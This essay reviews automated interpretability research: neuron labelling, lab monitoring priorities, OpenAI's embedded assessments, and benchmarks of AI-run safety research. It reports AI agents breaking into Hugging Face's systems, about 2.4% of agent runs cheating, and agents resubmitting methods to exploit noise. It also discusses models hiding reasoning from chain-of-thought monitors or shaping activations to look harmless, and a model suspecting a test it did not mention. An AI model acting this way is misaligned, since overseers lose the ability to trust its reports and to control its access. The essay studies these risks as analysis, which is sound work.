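Ball writes that frontier agents could do much of this analysis. So far, Cammarata has worked alongside AI tools, and the published results do not show what agents can do by themselves. On his account of neurons, the task is also harder than labelling them. He now thinks of a neuron less as a detector for some noun than as a gate that lets some things through to a region of the network and keeps others out. To describe a gate, an agent has to find out what happens downstream when it opens, which requires causal interventions as well as examples that activate the neuron.

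### Applause from OpenAI, shrugs from the field

OpenAI employees were the most enthusiastic. Ball suggested on social media that this might be one of the most important days in the history of deep learning, but he warned in his newsletter that Cammarata may well be wrong, or right about the neurons but wrong about what follows. Ball's colleague who posts as roon wrote that people could now start turning alignment into a "normal science".

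Interpretability researchers mostly found the work good but not revolutionary. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron was too loose, and several of the essay's examples still looked to him like mixtures. Mowshowitz, whose view is between those of the two camps, thinks the essay is an important update about how language models form but doesn't show that interpretability, let alone alignment, is about to be solved.

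Nanda's other objection is that researchers may make sense of some of what a neuron does, but will find it hard to guarantee a complete picture. This would be true even if every label were correct. In the Hindustan Times' illustration, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it activates together with one for socks, and neither label would reveal this. The example is fanciful, but Transluce found a mild version of the problem in its work on the capital of Texas, where a group of neurons with sensible labels did not have the effect those labels suggested.

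Cammarata's neurons are also all in the MLPs, which are only one part of a transformer and may be the easiest. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes MLPs as already fairly sparse and tractable. He expects researchers to need different tools for attention and for the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer adds to. Even if agents labelled every neuron correctly, they would still have to explain how attention heads move information between positions.

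In Qwen3-32B, the missing 2 to 4% would still come to between 65,000 and 131,000 poles. That is fine for studying how the model usually handles grammar, since most of the relevant neurons will have labels, but anyone who wants to rule out a hidden mechanism would have to look at those poles first.

### Goodfire's interest in the result

Goodfire sells interpretability, so it benefits if people believe neural networks are easy to understand. It raised $50 million less than a year after its founding, and *announcing our 50m series a* lists Anthropic among the investors. In February 2026, it raised another $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026).

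OpenAI was also interested. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI was trying to understand how its AI systems had caused security breaches. *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, from the same outlet, adds that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. The talks did not lead to a sale. Goodfire's managers thought the company would be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and had several developers as customers, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese summary of the reporting.

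This is a good reason to wait for a replication by people with no stake in the outcome. They wouldn't need Goodfire's help, because anyone can download Qwen3-32B and audit a random sample of its neurons. But none of this is evidence against the essay, and the OpenAI employees who praised it may not have known about the talks.

### Interpretability researchers inside OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups would assess the alignment of its models and the safeguards and monitoring around them. The groups are Goodfire, Transluce, METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

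According to Goodfire's announcement, as summarised by IT之家, the company will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its own platform to monitor training runs, investigate undesired behaviour and help improve alignment. The researchers will have access to signals from inside the models during training. Goodfire calls the focus of the work *model forensics*, which means analysing a model's internal computation to find problems that conventional monitoring may miss. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of them.

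The other groups have narrower questions. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, and METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will test four claims, one of which is that OpenAI would be able to detect a model's reasoning about subverting its developers.

Critics argue that the access falls short of the employee-like access Altman promised in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four, since "deep access" could mean almost anything. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*,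 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the four are good choices but agrees that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise.

Goodfire is also partly assessing its own work, because it helps to improve the training run. It is unclear from the public statements whether OpenAI will use Goodfire's readings only to fix faulty training tasks or also to reward and penalise the model. If OpenAI does the latter, the model might learn to produce activations that look harmless.

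In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the investigation that followed gives some idea of how AI systems perform as analysts. Three outside researchers had six days on site and far more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". According to Mother Jones, one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, or missed key details. These agents were reading plain-language records of behaviour, which should be easier to analyse than activations. This is one of the few reports on AI analysts working on a real incident under time pressure, and it is less encouraging than most of the benchmarks.

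### From whole models to particular problems

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had changed direction a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had largely given up on complete reverse engineering as a goal. They now start from a problem that matters for safety and choose a task on which they can measure progress. They try the simplest method first, even if it is only a prompt or a linear probe, and use something like a sparse autoencoder only if that fails.

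One reason was a disappointing result from earlier in 2025, when the team tested whether sparse autoencoders could help to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and found that simple linear probes did better. Astral Codex Ten describes the same disappointment across the field. Features that seemed clear turned out to be vague. A feature for God, for example, might activate on any awe-inspiring text. Attempts to use features for practical tasks like lie detection generally failed to beat simpler methods. Researchers gave up hope of finding a single technique that would explain everything.

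Anthropic had done more than any other company to promote the idea of decomposing a model into features. On 3 December 2026, its interpretability team announced in *Interpretability team priorities update*, by Lindsey, that it had moved away from trying to decompose models fully. The team's priorities are now to monitor models for misalignment they do not put into words and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour.

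One reason for the first priority is that people can rely less and less on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. As long as a model has to work through a difficult plan in writing, people or other AI systems can read the plan and object. This check fails if the model leaves out the part that matters, writes in a way that monitors can't follow, or becomes able to do more of the work without writing it down. Monitors then have only the model's activations to examine, and reading them becomes useful even if nobody can explain the whole model. Anthropic had already found signs in Claude's activations that it suspected a test when its written reasoning did not mention one.

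The second priority, finding causes, resembles the investigation of Claude Opus 4.6's Russian answers, in which researchers did not need to know what most of the model was doing.

### The whole map or one question at a time

Cammarata recommends nearly the opposite: understanding the whole network first and then measuring the part one cares about. He argues that this may be easier than finding a vague concept like deception among many unexplained neurons. He suspects there is no single "deception" inside a model, only smaller parts that combine in ways nobody will guess in advance. A researcher who trains a probe for deception has already decided what to look for and may miss the parts that don't fit.

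Pragmatists answer that a probe can be useful before anyone has mapped the network, and that researchers can measure how often it is right. Researchers may have to act within months, on models that developers are already training. Cammarata himself calls it highly speculative that neurons might be most of what people need. He draws the weaker conclusion that a network's own mechanisms should be part of the toolkit, and few pragmatists would object to that.

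The two approaches need different things from AI systems. A complete map requires millions of separate explanations, all of them reliable enough to build on, so small error rates add up. Suppose that agents label 98% of neurons correctly and that a behaviour depends on 200 neurons, about as many as Arora and colleagues found for grammatical agreement in Llama. On average, four of the labels would be wrong, and if the errors were independent, the chance that all 200 were right would be

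0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02

or about 2%. Someone investigating a single behaviour could afford to check all 200 by intervention.

Monitoring needs speed more than insight. A developer can run a lightweight probe on every token of a training run, then send the few transcripts it flags to a slower, more compute-intensive tool, such as an activation oracle. Transluce has now tried activation oracles on trillion-parameter models. Most of this monitoring is a fixed pipeline. An interpretability agent is better suited to finding the causes of a behaviour, because each result determines the next experiment. The agent can also test a supposed cause by fixing it and checking whether the behaviour goes away. Auditing agents already do a version of this work on models with planted faults, though they often fail to turn good evidence into the right hypothesis.

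The laboratories' new priorities therefore don't count against automation. DeepMind and Anthropic are now asking smaller questions, and the four claims are easiest to satisfy for those. However, a series of successful investigations is not a guarantee, because a team could trace a hundred bad behaviours to their causes and still have no evidence about a mechanism that has not yet produced any behaviour to investigate.

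A large set of neuron labels could be useful to both sides long before it is complete. An agent investigating why a model cheats on a coding task could look up which labelled neurons were unusually active and begin its experiments there. Wrong labels would slow the agent down but would not invalidate its conclusion, provided it tested each lead by intervention. Each test would also improve the neuron's label, and therefore the map that Cammarata hopes for.

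## 2023 to 2026: forecasts and stated goals for automated interpretability

Whether agents map whole networks or investigate one problem at a time, the plan depends on how soon they can work without much help. Two companies have set dated goals that bear on this, but only the first two in this table mention interpretability:

| Who set the goal, and when | Goal | Due | Position in December 2026 |
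|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | Solve the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people | July 2027 | OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, April 2025 | Interpretability reliably detects most problems in models | 2027 | Not yet due |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated research intern | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
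| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Not yet due |

There seems to be no public forecasting question about automated interpretability, so there is no crowd estimate to compare with these dates.

### A four-year plan that lasted ten months

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then. The team planned to build a trustworthy AI that was about as capable as a human alignment researcher, then use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem. Leike discussed the plan in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

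OpenAI planned to use automated interpretability to search for "problematic internals" and other automated tests to search for problematic behaviour. It would check the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and confirming that its methods detected the worst kinds of misalignment. In a LessWrong discussion of the announcement, someone replying on the team's behalf wrote that the team expected to rely heavily on AI-assisted oversight, with automated interpretability as one of several other "core pieces".

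Ten months later, both leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, so the company's plan failed long before its deadline. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get enough compute.

The check on deliberately misaligned models is still a good way to grade the field as a whole, and AuditBench comes close to that check. Even with the best tool, its agents missed the planted behaviour in about four of ten runs, though the agents ran on a small model. That is far from reliable, and seven months of the original four years remain.

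It will be hard to tell whether Amodei's goal has been met, because nobody can say what share of a model's problems a method detects without knowing all the problems.

OpenAI defines its research intern as a system that does well-defined tasks which would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the direction. In September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached this goal. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Such an intern could be useful in interpretability for tasks like patching every attention head in a model, but people would still need to decide whether attention heads are the right thing to study, which is not a well-defined task.

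OpenAI's 2028 goal is broader. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI wants a researcher that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment". Such a researcher could meet that description without doing any interpretability.

Interpretability researchers have mostly avoided dates. Tan thought in November 2025 that agents could already run the experiments, and Steinhardt claimed in January 2026 that general chatbots would become superhuman overseers too late. Neel Nanda was more sceptical, arguing in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025) that neither interpretability nor any other current approach was on track to detect deception in advanced systems with high reliability. Cammarata is optimistic, but mainly about how legible neurons are, which does not establish when agents will have read them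 all.

### Ten failures that came with benchmarks

Without direct forecasts, people have to judge from progress in automated AI research generally. The most encouraging result for safety is in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Agents retrained small models, of about 2 to 7 billion parameters, to correct ten failures such as flattery, deception and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training).

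The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and the procedure for each failure was:

1. Four agents surveyed the published methods.
2. Five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read the code. It rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
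4. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate evaluator scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The agents saw one another's results and tried again.

For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

c = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the score of the model before training and 1 is a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean over all n benchmarks:

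overall score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

A method that achieved 80%, 50% and 20% of the possible improvement on three benchmarks would score 0.43. If it achieved no improvement on the third, its overall score would be 0, so an agent could not succeed by improving only the easy benchmarks. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents did not know about. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they nearly always reduced the failure in Petri's test conversations. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples. The trained model came close to the released model's scores on these ten failures, though those scores are weak evidence of its alignment in other respects.

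Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing results. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison is unfair to the researchers because the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150, so being able to make many attempts is part of the advantage of using agents. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

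Chen and colleagues excluded the cheating runs, which were about 2.4% of the 1,601 agent runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score.

The study shows that AI systems can do useful safety research when someone else has defined success. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because public benchmarks for them existed. The agents never had to explain why a model flattered its users, and a training method can reduce flattery without anyone learning the mechanism behind it.

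To do the same for interpretability, researchers would need scores for explanations that agents could try to raise over hundreds of attempts. Existing scores are poor candidates, since automated scores for feature labels barely distinguish a trained network from a random one. Chen and colleagues found that agents that optimised a single benchmark did not produce methods that generalised, which is a reason to score explanations on several tests, such as predictions on new texts, causal interventions and whether a person can use the explanation. If these scores were combined as a geometric mean, an explanation that scored zero on one test would score zero overall.

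### Two rejected papers

Open-ended research has no such score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about personas and the other about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers.

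An agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 of credit for calls to Anthropic's models, further credit for GPUs, and full access to the web. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
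| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Both were clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help, and their initial ideas were close to the original authors' ideas. They tested these ideas on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up, dismissed the ideas, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

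The agents also had AI systems review their drafts. In dozens of rounds, the reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the original authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The checking worked fairly well, but it did not improve the research because the agents could not work out how to address the criticism.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same problems. Two papers are still a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. A blind review would avoid this bias but would be noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of them.

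The agents tend to treat weak negative results as findings. This would be particularly harmful in interpretability, where a report that a model has no mechanism for deception would look like evidence that the model is safe.

Evidence is mixed on whether models' research judgement is improving. According to gentic.news's summary of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the best model picked a better next step than the human researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But Anthropic also has a benchmark for taste in AI safety research, called TASTE. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that, without a shortcut in the test, scores on it are falling over time, and that OpenAI's models have dropped below chance. He suggests that the models' standards for good research may simply differ from the benchmark's. That would also be a problem, because people would have no agreed way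 to decide which standard was right.

### How much faster AI research has become

AI systems already do much of the work inside the laboratories. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a prototype of the R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic published in September 2026. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, running from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it does most of the task from a general request while a person supervises.

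Anthropic used its own models to rate the company's work from internal records such as Slack messages. The share of work rated AL4 rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% was rated AL3 or above, and none was rated AL5.

The index measures who does the work, so it would rise even if agents did the work badly. It also covers all of Anthropic's AI research and development, most of which is not about safety. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the compute for AI research and development, and about 12% of the portion that AI systems directed. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, cites Anthropic's warning that compute is an imperfect measure, because safety research can take a lot of time without using much compute. The published figures do not show how much of the safety compute went to interpretability.

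METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed in November. METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 of its employees. Most of the METR staff concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the rate of improvement was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

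Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress within a year, but changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and has little confidence in this conclusion.

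Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal.

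METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report Anthropic wrote in August. Publicly, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The two statements are compatible because 1.97 is below 2, but they leave readers with different impressions. This is a reason to have outsiders grade goals like OpenAI's research intern, where the company both sets the target and decides whether it has been reached.

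In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors), Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected general AI research to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's central estimate is well above that, although the top of Greenblatt's range meets the bottom of METR's. If METR's central estimate is right, Greenblatt, a careful researcher, underestimated how fast AI research would accelerate. Forecasts that agents will be slow to take over interpretability could be wrong in the same way.

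### From faster experiments to faster understanding

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal polls, where those using the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers and partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally.

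The second reason applies strongly to interpretability. If AI makes a share p of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project speeds up by

1 / (1 − p + p/k)

Suppose half the work on a circuit is running experiments and the other half is deciding whether the explanation is right. If AI makes the experiments 12 times as fast, the whole project will be only about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant experiments would only double the project's speed. For a larger speedup, AI systems would have to speed up the checking as well, and people would need good reasons to trust the result.

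Counting output has a similar problem. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's figure that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his analysis. For interpretability, the equivalent assumption would be that each machine-written explanation is worth as much as a human one, which nobody has established.

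Faster AI research also means that the next model to interpret arrives sooner. A method that takes a year to develop may now have to work on a model that is ahead by what used to be two years of progress.

### Why the trends cannot simply be compared

The length of task that AI agents can complete has recently doubled about every four months, or grown about eightfold a year. The compute developers use to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. Neither figure measures how well agents can interpret models or how hard those models are to interpret, so comparing them doesn't show whether agents are improving faster than the models they have to explain.

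Measurements of the task length agents can handle come mostly from software tasks with definite answers, and usually refer to tasks that an agent completes half the time. An agent that could explain a model's decisions correctly half the time would be a useful assistant but a poor basis for a safety decision. The time a task takes also doesn't always reflect its difficulty in interpretability research. Cammarata's idea about the V shape, for example, took him only seconds.

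Training compute is also a poor measure of how hard a model is to explain. If a developer uses five times as much compute and divides the increase evenly between a larger model and more training text, the model has about √5, or 2.2, times as many parameters. If the developer uses all the extra compute for reinforcement learning, the model gains no parameters but may learn much more complicated behaviour.

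A useful comparison would follow the error rate of explanations. Researchers would ask the same questions about successive subject models and count how often an agent's explanation fails to predict what the model does in new situations. If better agents divide the error rate e by a each year, and newer subject models multiply it by b, then

e(next year) = e × b/a

Suppose that agents now get 20% of explanations wrong and that better agents halve the error rate each year, so a is 2. If errors are 1.5 times as likely when explaining newer models, the rate falls to 15% after a year. If they are 3 times as likely, it rises to 30%, even though the agents have improved just as much.

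Estimates of a are rough at best. On SAEScientist-Bench, the difference between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 was smaller than the variation between runs. Transluce's scaling curves, which show how certain trained readers improve with size and data, are also mainly useful for estimating a. To estimate b, researchers would have to test the same agent on subject models ranging from a few billion parameters to a trillion, using questions whose answers they can check at every size.

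*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds that existing evidence is not enough to forecast how automation will develop, even for AI research in general. It recommends collecting better indicators, because the public depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. For interpretability, outsiders could collect much of the evidence themselves by running the same agent on open models of very different sizes.
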